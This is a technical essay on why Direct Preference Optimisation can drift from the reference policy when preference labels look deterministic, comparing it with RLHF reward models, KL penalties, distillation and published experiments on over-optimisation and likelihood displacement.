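Azar and colleagues tested their argument on a problem with three possible responses, a, b and c, and no prompt. The policy consisted of three adjustable scores. They trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, using a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine pairs drawn with replacement. The results hardly varied across the ten random seeds they used for each setting.

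The main dataset had one comparison for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. With DPO, the policy ended up always choosing a, at every β tested. With IPO, an alternative loss, the policy stayed near the reference when β was large.

This is what the graph condition predicts, since no arrow leads back to a. The experiment also shows that approaching the limit need not take 10¹⁷ units of time. Adam's updates shrink much more slowly than the gradients do, which removes much of the delay in the table above. The experiment is weak evidence about language models, because a policy with three independent scores can move in whatever direction lowers the loss. The algebra already implied the outcome, but the experiment confirms that an ordinary optimiser can produce it in a finite number of steps.

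Azar and colleagues list a cyclic dataset, in which a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, but concentrate on the ordered one. The cyclic dataset would have been a useful contrast. Each of its pairs has an observed win rate of 100%, as in the ordered dataset, but a chain of wins now leads from every response to every other. The best-fitting rewards are equal, so DPO's optimum is the reference policy.

The paper's next example is meant to show the reverse effect, in which DPO eliminates a response that never wins. The claim is correct, but the paper's dataset cannot demonstrate it. The dataset has only two comparisons, one in which a beat b and one in which b beat a, and c does not appear. The DPO loss therefore depends only on the difference between the scores of a and b, so the gradient on c's score is zero. This agrees with the formula of Calandriello and colleagues, several of whom also worked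 on the original paper, in which each response's gradient is multiplied by the probability of sampling that response. If training starts from equal probabilities, a and b are also already at their optimum, so no probabilities should change. Yet the paper reports that DPO ignored the reference policy at every β.

The printed dataset does not support the reported curves, though the experiment may have used a different one. The November 2023 preprint and the 2024 conference version print the same two comparisons, so typesetting the later version did not introduce the mismatch. Adding a third comparison, in which b beat c, would produce the effect that the text describes. The pair of a and c would still be unobserved, c would have no wins, and DPO would drive the probability of c to zero while a and b shared the probability equally.

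The conference version adds an experiment with four responses whose preferences are neither deterministic nor consistent with any single ranking. Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 IPO picked response 4, which beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO picked response 1. They attribute DPO's choice to response 1's 99% win rate against response 2, which they say skews the preferences heavily in response 1's favour. The table gives the published preference probabilities for each pair of responses and some results that follow from them. The averages include each response's 50% win rate against itself.

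| Response | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Average win rate | Average log-odds | DPO optimum at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 | −1.15 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.27 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Response 4 comes first on every measure. Response 1's 99% win adds 4.6 to its total log-odds, compared with 1.1 for a 75% win, but its losses to responses 3 and 4 bring that total down to 2.4, below response 4's 3.3.

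The average log-odds describe DPO's optimum only when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and these do not. The gradient formula shows that, at the actual optimum, each response's implied win rate against the sampled opponents equals its true win rate. If the opponents are equally common and the reference policy is uniform, the response with the highest average win rate therefore gets the highest probability. That is response 4 at every β, and it should get more than 99.9% at β = 0.1.

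Raising the 99% win rate to 99.9% would put response 1 ahead on average log-odds, but DPO's optimum would still favour response 4. It would do so even at exactly 100%, because response 2 sometimes beats response 3, which sometimes beats response 1, so all the rewards stay finite.

The paper also reports that DPO failed to stay near the reference policy in this experiment as β increased. With the printed probabilities, it should have succeeded, because at β = 10 the optimum gives response 4 a probability of 0.27, against 0.25 under the reference policy. Both discrepancies could come from a misprint in the matrix or from training on a small sample of labels in which some responses never lost. The failure at p = 1 can be shown without this experiment, but the experiment should not be used as evidence that DPO picks the wrong response when preferences are lopsided but p is below 1.

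## How often do real preference data look deterministic?

In most preference datasets, nearly every pair looks deterministic because only one person labelled it, so the observed preference is 0% or 100% no matter how evenly a larger group would split. When several people label the same pair, they disagree a good deal, which suggests that true preferences are much less one-sided than single labels imply. But DPO trains on those labels, and if the policy can fit each pair separately, one label per pair is enough to leave the loss with no finite minimiser.

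### One label per pair

Suppose that a judge prefers y_w with probability p, and that n judges label the pair independently. The chance that they all agree is

pⁿ + (1−p)ⁿ

| True p | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

A developer would need 14 labels per pair at p = 0.8, 29 at p = 0.9 and 299 at p = 0.99 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dissenting label. If a pair has only one label, that label favours the less popular response one time in five at p = 0.8, and the DPO loss then pushes the policy towards that response without limit.

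Single labels are common because they make a labelling budget cover more pairs. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison for their Reddit summaries, to get through as many comparisons as possible. For the dialogues in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a crowdworker talked to a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose one to continue with, so each pair records one person's choice. Rafailov and colleagues trained on both datasets in the original DPO experiments. Nearly all their human-labelled pairs therefore looked deterministic, but DPO still did well, so single labels alone do not ruin a training run of ordinary length.

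Some newer datasets have several labels per pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. If each annotator prefers a given response with probability p = 0.8, four annotators would still agree unanimously 41% of the time. To measure disagreement on the Reddit summaries, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, had to discard every comparison with a single label, which left 3,217 pairs with an average of 7.6 labels each.

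Even when a dataset has several labels per pair, developers often take a majority vote before training, so a 3–1 split gets the same label as a 4–0 one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref with and without this step. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the model trained on majority votes gave its favoured response an average preference probability of 66%, compared with 58% for the model trained on every individual label.

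### How often judges agree

Agreement between judges gives some idea of the true preference probabilities. If two judges come from the same pool and decide independently, they agree on a pair with probability p² + (1−p)², which equals ½ + ½(2p−1)². So if the average agreement over a dataset is A, then

average of (2p−1)² = 2A − 1

A deterministic pair contributes 1 to this average, and no pair contributes less than 1/2, so the share of deterministic pairs can't exceed 2A − 1. The table applies this bound to published agreement rates and gives the p that would produce each rate if all pairs had the same p.

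| Judges and comparisons | Agreement | p if all pairs are alike | Largest possible share of deterministic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, DPO against PPO summaries | 65% | 0.77 | 30% |
| Labellers, Reddit summaries | 72% | 0.83 | 44% |
| InstructGPT, training labellers | 73% | 0.84 | 45% |
| InstructGPT, held-out labellers | 77% | 0.87 | 55% |
| Volunteers, PPO at temperature 1 against temperature 0 | 87% | 0.93 | 74% |

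The first and last rows come from the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, the second from Stiennon and colleagues, and the other two from Ouyang and colleagues. The 65% comes from only about 125 comparisons with two judgements each, so its standard error is about four percentage points. The upper limits in the last column are generous, because a dataset reaches them only if judges choose at random on all the remaining pairs.

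Agreement depends heavily on how different the two responses are. The volunteers agreed 87% of the time when one summary came from PPO at a temperature that made it much worse, and 65% when both came from good policies. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another about 65% of the time on two samples from the same policy and about 80% when comparing a supervised model's summary with a human one. Pairs become harder to judge as a policy improves and its responses become more alike, so preferences over its own samples are probably less deterministic than those over an older, more varied dataset.

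When Stiennon and colleagues discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the disagreement over summaries therefore came from oversight or different readings of the criteria, and a more careful procedure would give more deterministic preferences. For open-ended requests, taste seems to matter more. Excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that annotators favoured different responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They read samples of these cases and attributed most to causes such as length, format or an ambiguous prompt. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Errors in a response contributed to only 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

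A single annotator is not perfectly consistent either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for cases where one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to very similar prompts and responses. The typical annotator in the two datasets it examined did this routinely, so the inconsistency was not limited to a few careless people. Having one trusted judge label a whole dataset would therefore make the labels look deterministic without making the underlying preferences deterministic.

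### Labels that are deterministic by design

In some datasets, the preferred response wins every time because of how the developers built the pairs. If a program checks answers to maths problems, a correct answer always beats an incorrect one. The true value of p is then 1, and collecting more labels would not change it. The CodeContests experiment, in which DPO training led to meaningless code, also paired correct programs with incorrect ones.

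Developers also build pairs by taking the preferred response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. The label then always favours the stronger model, though people might not always agree. In the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, people preferred PPO's summaries at temperature 1 to those at temperature 0 17% of the time. They preferred the supervised model's summaries to those from PPO at its best setting 43% of the time. A rule that always labelled the better system's summary as preferred would have recorded 100% in both comparisons, but people preferred that summary only about 83% and 57% of the time.

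Labels based on a score have a similar problem. In the sentiment experiment, a tiny difference in the classifier's scores produced the same label as a huge one. Automatic labelling can avoid this. In one of the datasets used by Halpern and colleagues, ten reward models vote on each pair, which gives frequencies between 0 and 1.

### Why single labels give infinite rewards

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are finite only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other, which means the graph of wins is strongly connected. Butler and Whelan give an equivalent test, due to Ford, that the rewards are finite unless the responses can be split into two groups with one group winning every comparison between them.

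The place where an upset occurs matters as well as whether there is one. Here are three small datasets for responses A, B and C:

| Results | Graph | Fitted chance that A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beat B, B beat C | A → B → C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A beat B, B beat A, B beat C | A ⇄ B → C | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A beat B, B beat C, C beat A | A → B → C → A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

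In the second dataset, the upset between A and B makes their rewards equal, but C has still never won, so its reward is infinitely lower than theirs. In the third, C's win over A completes a cycle, so all three rewards are finite.

In a strongly connected graph, every response has at least one win and at least one loss. A response that appears in only one pair, labelled once, can't have both, so datasets of separate, singly labelled pairs always fail the test. If such a pair is labelled several times, the fitted reward difference is finite only if the labels disagree. The first table in this section therefore also gives the chance that this difference is infinite.

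Ranking more responses to a prompt does not make the preference data less deterministic if one person does all the ranking. The higher-ranked response wins every comparison, so the top response wins all of its comparisons and the bottom one loses all of its own.

A Bradley-Terry model can lack finite scores even when each item is compared many times. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, uses the 2008 season of American professional football as an example. Each of the 32 teams played 13 others, but the Detroit Lions won no games, so the model has no finite set of scores. Preference datasets are far sparser. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, whereas estimating a separate score for each response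 would take at least on the order of N log N. By contrast, a public leaderboard they cite ranks 130 language models using more than 1.7 million comparisons.

This weakens one of the theoretical arguments for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues note that DPO inherits the Bradley–Terry model's consistency, meaning its estimates approach the true values as data accumulate, under suitable assumptions about the data. They cite *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, whose results require comparisons that link all the items and are numerous enough for the weaker item to sometimes win. If each pair has one label and each response has its own reward, collecting more data adds responses to score without increasing the number of labels per response.

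Chen and colleagues prove that DPO has exactly one optimum in a more favourable setting, where the loss uses the full table of preference probabilities and every response has some chance of appearing. By the graph condition, a table whose entries all lie strictly between 0 and 1 is enough for a single optimum here. A dataset with one label per comparison has only a few of these entries, each recorded as 0 or 1.

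### Policies that only have to drop the losers

Fisch and colleagues give a short proof (their Proposition 1) that every log-ratio gap goes to infinity when the pairs have no responses in common and each pair is labelled once. The loss is then a sum of terms −ln σ(βh), one for each pair. If each response has its own adjustable parameter, training can lower each term without affecting the others.

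Their Corollary 1 shows that any policy then minimises the loss if it gives every loser zero probability and every winner a nonzero probability, however small.

Suppose A beat B and C beat D, once each, and E stands for a response that nobody has compared with anything. The reference policy gives all five a probability of 0.2. Here are two policies that have almost eliminated the losers:

| | A and C (each) | B and D (each) | E | h for each pair | Loss per pair at β = 0.1 |
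|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| First policy | 0.4 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.2 | 45 | 0.011 |
| Second policy | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.999998 | 78 | 0.0004 |

The second policy has the lower loss, although it almost never writes either response that judges preferred. A probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ is ordinary for a long response from a language model. Raising β lowers both losses but gives no reason to prefer the first policy.

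The corollary describes which policies minimise the loss, but not which policy training reaches. If each response had its own score, as the proof assumes, gradient descent would raise the scores of A and C, lower those of B and D, and leave E's unchanged. E's probability would then shrink towards zero, and the probabilities of A and C would each approach one half. Training can reach the second policy only if updating the model on one response also changes the scores of others.

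### Do shared parameters prevent the failure?

The best reason to doubt that the argument applies to real training is that a language model shares its parameters across prompts. What it learns from one pair affects its predictions for the others, so it can estimate a soft preference even when each pair has only one label.

Suppose a reward has one parameter, θ, which it adds to the score of the longer response in each pair. Four prompts have one labelled pair each, and the longer response wins in three of them. Every label is deterministic and no response appears twice, but the best-fitting reward difference is ln 3, or about 1.1, which implies that longer responses win 75% of the time. The fourth pair, in which the shorter response wins, prevents θ from growing without limit.

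Suppose the model also has a parameter for politeness, and the short winner was more polite than the loser, while politeness was equal in the other three pairs. Increasing the weight on length by 1 and the weight on politeness by 2 raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's by 1 in all four pairs. Repeating this step lowers the loss every time, so the loss no longer has a finite minimum.

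As Sun and colleagues explain, a Bradley–Terry model with shared features is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The loss has no minimum at finite parameter values if and only if some direction in the parameters orders at least one pair correctly and none wrongly. Statisticians call the data completely separable if one direction orders every pair correctly. Such a direction exists whenever the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as pairs, even if the labels are random.

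A large model has far more parameters than its preference dataset has examples. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 170,000 dialogues, or about 16,000 parameters per dialogue. Fisch and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to argue that their assumptions are more realistic than they look. Language models aren't linear in their parameters, but their log-ratio gaps are approximately linear for small parameter changes.

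Conflicting labels give only partial protection. If two people disagree about a pair, widening the gap for one label narrows it for the other, so a separating direction has to leave that pair's gap unchanged. With enough parameters, it can still widen the gaps of all the other pairs, just as C's reward fell without limit in the earlier example even though A and B had split their comparisons.

Counting parameters shows that a separating direction is likely to exist, but not that training moves the parameters far along it. Training accuracy, the share of training pairs that the implicit reward ranks as labelled, would be more direct evidence. With 72% agreement between judges, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match at most 83% of single labels on new pairs. Training accuracy well above 83% would therefore mean that the policy had memorised individual labels.

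The accuracy logged during the first pass through the data doesn't show how well the policy fits the training pairs, because the program computes it on each batch before the policy has trained on those pairs. It has to be measured again afterwards. Many developers stop after one pass, partly to avoid memorisation. Halpern and colleagues trained their reward models for one pass, citing the small size of preference datasets relative to the model's capacity.

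If the shared parameters do allow the gaps to grow, they can also send probability to responses outside the dataset. Fisch and colleagues show this with a bag-of-words model, which has one parameter per token and ignores word order. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, all equally likely at first, and a single pair in which "a b" beats "a c". The two responses differ only in b and c, so training raises the parameter for b, lowers the one for c by the same amount and leaves a alone:

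| Change in the parameter for b | Gap h | Probability of "a b" (preferred) | Probability of "b b" (never compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The preferred response's probability rises slightly at first, then shifts almost entirely to "b b", which repeats the token that distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one. Fisch and colleagues prove that in such a model an upper bound on the preferred response's probability never rises during training. The effect is strongest when the two responses are nearly identical. In those pairs, most of the preferred response is tokens it shares with the rejected one, and training does nothing to keep their probability from falling.

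## Why is a separate reward model less exposed?

A reward model trains on the same labels as DPO and with the same logistic loss, so it should also give an infinite reward to a response that wins every comparison. Azar and colleagues agree that both RLHF and DPO are vulnerable in principle. In practice, RLHF has two protections. Developers usually stop or regularise reward-model training while the rewards are still moderate, and the second stage of RLHF applies the KL penalty to responses the policy itself generates.

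### Rewards that stay finite

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example of a reward model failing on its own. Response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have true rewards of 0. Judges compare responses 1 and 2 a thousand times, but responses 1 and 3 only once. Response 3 has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it does, its best-fitting reward is infinitely higher than response 1's, and RLHF would produce response 3 every time, whatever the value of β.

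Zhu and colleagues show that if all the rewards start out equal, one step of gradient descent moves each response's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the unlucky case, response 1 would typically have 731 wins and 270 losses, a net score of +461, while response 3 has a net score of +1. So a briefly trained reward model ranks response 1 first, whereas training to convergence on the same data would put response 3 infinitely far ahead.

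Azar and colleagues argue that this kind of underfitting keeps the policy close to the reference when every observed preference is 0% or 100%, because the reward model's rewards stay finite and never get near their infinite optimum. If training stops with the winner 3 points ahead of the loser, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by e^(3/β), which is finite and depends on β again. The second column of the table gives the winner's probability when the reference policy is evenly split.

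| β | RLHF, reward difference held at 3 | DPO, stopped at t = 11.04 | DPO optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.574 | 0.683 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 1 |
| 0.1 | above 0.9999 | 0.745 | 1 |

Comparing the second column with the last is a little unfair to DPO, because the reward model is underfitted while the DPO policy has fully converged. DPO can stop early too, and a run that stops when the implicit rewards differ by 3 gives exactly the probabilities in the second column.

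The separate stage helps because the reward model is trained without β. A developer can fit the rewards once, check them on held-out pairs, and then choose β. In DPO, β also changes the speed of training. The third column applies the earlier training equation, u + e^u = 1 + 2β²t, where u is the difference in implicit rewards. At t = 11.04, u is 3 with β = 1, 7.7 with β = 10, and 0.11 with β = 0.1. The run with β = 0.1 has the weakest nominal penalty, yet it ends up closer to the reference than the run with β = 1. To stop at u = 3 for every β, a developer would have to train for a time proportional to 1/β².

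Song and colleagues prove a general limit on how far finite rewards can take the policy. If every reward lies between −R and R, the RLHF optimum satisfies

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

Staying at the reference policy incurs no penalty, so the optimal policy must earn at least β × KL more reward than the reference does. No policy can earn more than 2R extra. Song and colleagues note that implementations commonly clip or normalise rewards, which bounds them even if the reward model's raw outputs are unbounded.

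If rewards span 3 points, the limit on divergence is 0.3 at β = 10 and 30 at β = 0.1. With an underfitted reward model, the penalty still works at the usual β of 0.1, but only weakly, because a divergence limit of 30 is hardly a restriction.

Azar and colleagues support their explanation by citing earlier RLHF work in which regularising the reward model was important. Their own experiments compare DPO with IPO and include no reward model, so they do not test this part of the argument.

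### A penalty on the policy's own responses

Underfitting limits how strongly the policy favours a winner over the loser it beat. It does nothing about responses that judges never compared, and here the second protection matters. Xu and colleagues, whose tuned PPO outperformed DPO, illustrate it with three possible responses and a single preference pair, in which response 1 beat response 2:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
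|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A possible DPO policy | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss is minimised whenever the loser's probability reaches zero and the winner's stays above zero, so DPO can put a probability of 0.9 on response 3, which the reference policy never produces. PPO can't, because any probability on response 3 makes the KL divergence infinite. So a policy that minimises the DPO loss may not be an RLHF optimum, even though the RLHF optimum for a best-fitting reward also minimises the DPO loss.

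PPO's policy in the table still gives response 2 zero probability. The single label is deterministic and the example assumes a reward model that fits it perfectly, so the KL penalty fails for that pair under both methods. If the reward difference were 3 and β = 1, RLHF would instead choose responses 1 and 2 with probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047.

A real language model gives almost no response a probability of exactly zero, so the barrier in RLHF is high but not infinite. Suppose the reference policy gave response 3 a log-probability of −100. At β = 0.1, the reward model would have to score it about 10 points above response 1 before the best policy produced the two equally often. Song and colleagues concede that an unbounded score for an unseen response would defeat RLHF too, so the sampled KL penalty is reliable only if the rewards are finite.

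Xu and colleagues looked for the same effect in small neural networks, with eight prompts and eight responses. The preference pairs covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO gave them low probabilities and learned the correct answers. They credit the explicit KL penalty, but it is probably not the whole reason. Doubling a probability of 0.11 adds little to the divergence, and PPO had to move the policy much further than that to reach the correct answers. The reward model may have scored the correct answers higher than the responses it overrated.

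Song and colleagues ran a cleaner test, by adding a sampled KL penalty to DPO without adding a reward model. Their method, HyPO, computes the usual DPO loss on the preference pairs. It also has the current policy write responses to the same prompts, and uses these only to estimate the divergence, so they need no labels. A new setting, λ, weights the extra penalty. On Reddit summaries, with three random seeds per result, GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary won:

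| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The sampled penalty reduced the drift by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one. HyPO also kept the policy nearer to the reference than DPO did when training continued for five passes through the data. The summaries improved, but HyPO's win rate remained below published PPO results on the task.

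But HyPO does not fix DPO's failure on a deterministic pair. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, reducing the loser's probability to zero removes the initial DPO loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) and adds a divergence penalty of λ ln 2. At β = 0.1, for any λ below 1, the combined loss is still lowest when the loser's probability is zero. The sampled penalty mainly discourages the policy from moving probability to responses that the reference model rarely generates.

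### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues made the opposite change, adding a reward model but no sampling. They first train a reward model on the preference pairs, and use it to score every response in the dataset once. Then they train the policy to make its implicit rewards differ by the same amount as the reward model's scores, using the squared loss

[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − βh]²

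For each pair, the loss is lowest when the gap h equals (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β. If the reward difference is 3, the gap is 0.3 at β = 10 and 30 at β = 0.1, the same as under RLHF. The loss rises again past that gap, so training doesn't keep widening it. The labels matter only through the reward model, and swapping the two responses leaves the loss unchanged, so the method also works on unlabelled pairs. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation gives the RLHF optimum for the chosen reward if the reward is finite and the pairs cover every possible response.

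Language-model datasets never cover every response, and distillation shares DPO's weakness when responses are missing. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats distillation as classification with soft labels, in which the reward model's preference probability replaces a label of 100%. The paper points out that a finite target still fixes only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, as the DPO loss does, so both can fall.

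To test whether distillation helps in training, Fisch and colleagues simulated biased preference data. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the Reddit summaries and relabelled every pair with it, so that they could later score each policy with the same model that had produced the labels. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs from the relabelled data, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 0.2 to 0.8 (it was 0.61 in the full relabelled data). They compared distillation with DPO and IPO on each training set, tuning β separately for each method.

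Distillation from a single reward model achieved significantly higher oracle reward than DPO or IPO when the longer summary won in at most 50% of pairs or in more than 60%. Above 60%, it was the best of all the methods. On datasets that favoured short summaries, the best results generally came from an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. The policy matched whichever reward model was closest to its current implicit rewards, with an extra penalty for moving away from the reference. DPO with a similar penalty but no reward model did not perform as well as distillation, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gain.

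They also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues without adding any bias, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra judge the answers:

| Method | Wins against the starting model | Wins against DPO | Losses to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.2% | – | – |
| Distillation, one reward model | 65.6% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Distillation, ensemble | 65.8% | 49.7% | 46.9% |

The ensemble's lead is small, and part of it may come from the extra penalty. Distillation from a single reward model, which most closely matches the explanation by Azar and colleagues, tied with DPO.

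These results show that a policy can benefit from an explicit reward model even without reinforcement learning, but they give the underfitting explanation only moderate support. The summarisation experiment varied a bias in the data rather than how deterministic the preferences were, and it measured oracle reward rather than the size of the log-ratio gaps. IPO also has a finite target for every pair, yet it still did worse than distillation when the data favoured short summaries, so finite gaps can't be distillation's only advantage. A reward model also distinguishes slightly better responses from much better ones, whereas IPO uses the same target for all pairs. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a separate preference model's estimated probabilities improved offline training.

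It is also unclear whether the reward models were underfitted. They trained for 3,000 steps of 64 pairs, which is more than six passes through 30,000 pairs, while the policies trained for at most about five passes. A more direct test would vary only how long the reward model trains and measure how far the resulting policies move.

### Finite rewards can still be wrong

Finite rewards can still be inaccurate. Zhu and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, used that model to label dialogues, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. The smaller models' loss on unseen pairs began to rise after one or two passes through the data. They then ran PPO against the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is about the best that early stopping can do. The true reward was falling within a few thousand steps.

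Their remedy is to soften the labels during training. After each pass, every label moves part of the way towards the reward model's own prediction. By their equations, a pair with unanimous labels then settles at a finite reward difference d, where

1 − σ(d) = c × d

and c is the speed at which the labels change divided by the speed at which the rewards do. With c = 0.01, the difference ends at about 3.4. PPO trained against these reward models kept improving by the true judge's standard. The method still needs a sensible stopping time, because if the labels for a pair conflict at all, its reward difference eventually shrinks to zero.

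More preference data also helps, but slowly. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analysed how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons when its divergence from the reference is at most K. In their model, the gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

Once the budget K exceeds about ln M, the data can't support further optimisation, and raising K risks optimising for the reward model's errors. If the formula held exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only 40%.

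To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels. For each number of comparisons, they recorded the highest true reward that optimisation reached. A curve in √(ln M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation, much more than curves in M or √M did. A curve in ln M fitted almost as well.

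In most of these runs the labels were noiseless, so the response with the higher true reward was always labelled as preferred. The reward models trained for one pass on these labels and were still useful for choosing better responses, which is consistent with the underfitting argument. However, the experiments only selected or reweighted responses that the reference policy had already generated. They did not train a policy, so they can't show how far PPO would drift with the same reward models.

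A developer can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated rounds of reward modelling and policy training with simulated feedback. Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round, as the reward models came closer to the true preferences.

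## What happens in language models trained with DPO?

Language models trained with DPO often improve at first, then get worse as they move further from the reference policy. Many also become less likely to write the responses that judges preferred. Log-ratio gaps that grow without limit could produce both effects, but both also occur under losses with a finite target. Deterministic labels are therefore not the only cause, though raising β is less effective at limiting the damage when labels are deterministic.

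### Quality rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with IPO and with SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, at seven values of β. Each run trained an open Pythia model with 1, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters for one pass through 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 then judged how often the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts beat those in the dataset.

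Under all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence from the reference policy up to a point, then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation: further training improves the objective and worsens the responses. The results roughly followed the curve

win rate ≈ d × (a − b ln d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with a and b fitted to the data. Earlier work had used the same formula for RLHF policies trained against imperfect reward models. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the shape of the curve says little about the mechanism.

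Runs with a small β usually performed best after about 25% of the data, then quality fell while the divergence kept growing. The smallest model reached much higher divergences than the larger ones at the same β, and began to over-optimise almost immediately. Quality rose and fell similarly when a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was trained on Anthropic's dialogues with DPO or SLiC.

Most of the Reddit comparisons have a single label, so the pairs look deterministic. But after a quarter of one pass, a model has trained on about 23,000 pairs only once each, so no pair's gap has been widened repeatedly. The early decline must therefore come from what the model learns across many pairs, such as a preference for length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. Correcting for length changed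 the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but quality still declined at high divergence.

The three losses also help to separate the possible causes. Here they are in the form used for these experiments, with z = βh:

| Loss | Formula | Effect on a pair once βh exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −ln σ(z) | Keeps widening the gap, ever more weakly |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | Stops widening the gap |
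| IPO | (z − 1)² | Narrows the gap again |

SLiC's loss stops falling once the gap reaches 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1. It still over-optimised about as much as DPO, so over-optimisation does not require an infinite target. IPO generally ended at a lower divergence for the same β, and the largest model showed little or no over-optimisation with it. This supports Azar and colleagues' warning that DPO restrains the policy too weakly. But because SLiC did no better than DPO, IPO's advantage may come more from pulling back pairs that overshoot its target than from the target being finite.

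β still had a clear effect on the final divergence under every loss, including DPO, as one would expect of runs that stop after a single pass. A developer can use β to limit drift in such a run, but has to find a suitable value by experiment, because the same β allowed very different divergences in models of different sizes.

The usual training metrics would not have revealed the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO, accuracy had a weak positive relation to the win rate, but only because larger models ranked more pairs correctly and wrote better summaries. The relation disappeared among models of the same size.

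Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues blame the losses, which leave the probability of uncompared responses undetermined even when the labels for a pair conflict. To illustrate this, they trained a small recurrent network on a single preference pair, using short sequences of three possible actions. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the training data, and repeated DPO runs distributed that share differently.

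### Preferred responses become less probable

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for when the probability of preferred responses falls even as the preference loss improves. They call it benign if the probability shifts to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiments, each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

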